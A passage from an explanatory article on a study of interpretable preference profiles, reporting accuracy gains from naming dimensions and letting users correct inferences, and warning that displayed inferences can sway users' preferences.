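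| *Accuracy, in percentage points* | | |
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding affirm-or-remove feedback | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding five-step feedback | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| *Preference for the profile with feedback, on a six-point scale* | | |
| Affirm or remove | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Five steps | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Naming the dimensions gave the largest gain and needed no extra work from participants. Feedback helped most after only a few choices and less as participants made more. The gains depend on a good value of μ. The setting used during the sessions gave people's words too much weight, and Wojtowicz and colleagues obtained the figures above by choosing better settings afterwards, using cross-validation to avoid overstating the gains. They advise running a small pilot for each new subject.

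People may also accept an inference because it is on the screen. The five-step version has a level already selected, and Wu's participants defended whole answers that they had rejected a moment before. Wu also cites experiments in which such false feedback changed what people chose later. Showing someone a wrong inference could therefore shift their preferences slightly towards it.

The results for films give some reason to worry. Affirming and removing inferences did not improve predictions at all, yet people clearly preferred the resulting profiles and rated the resulting predictions as more accurate, perhaps because the profiles repeated what they had just agreed to. A developer who only asked users whether their profile looked right would have concluded that the feedback was working.
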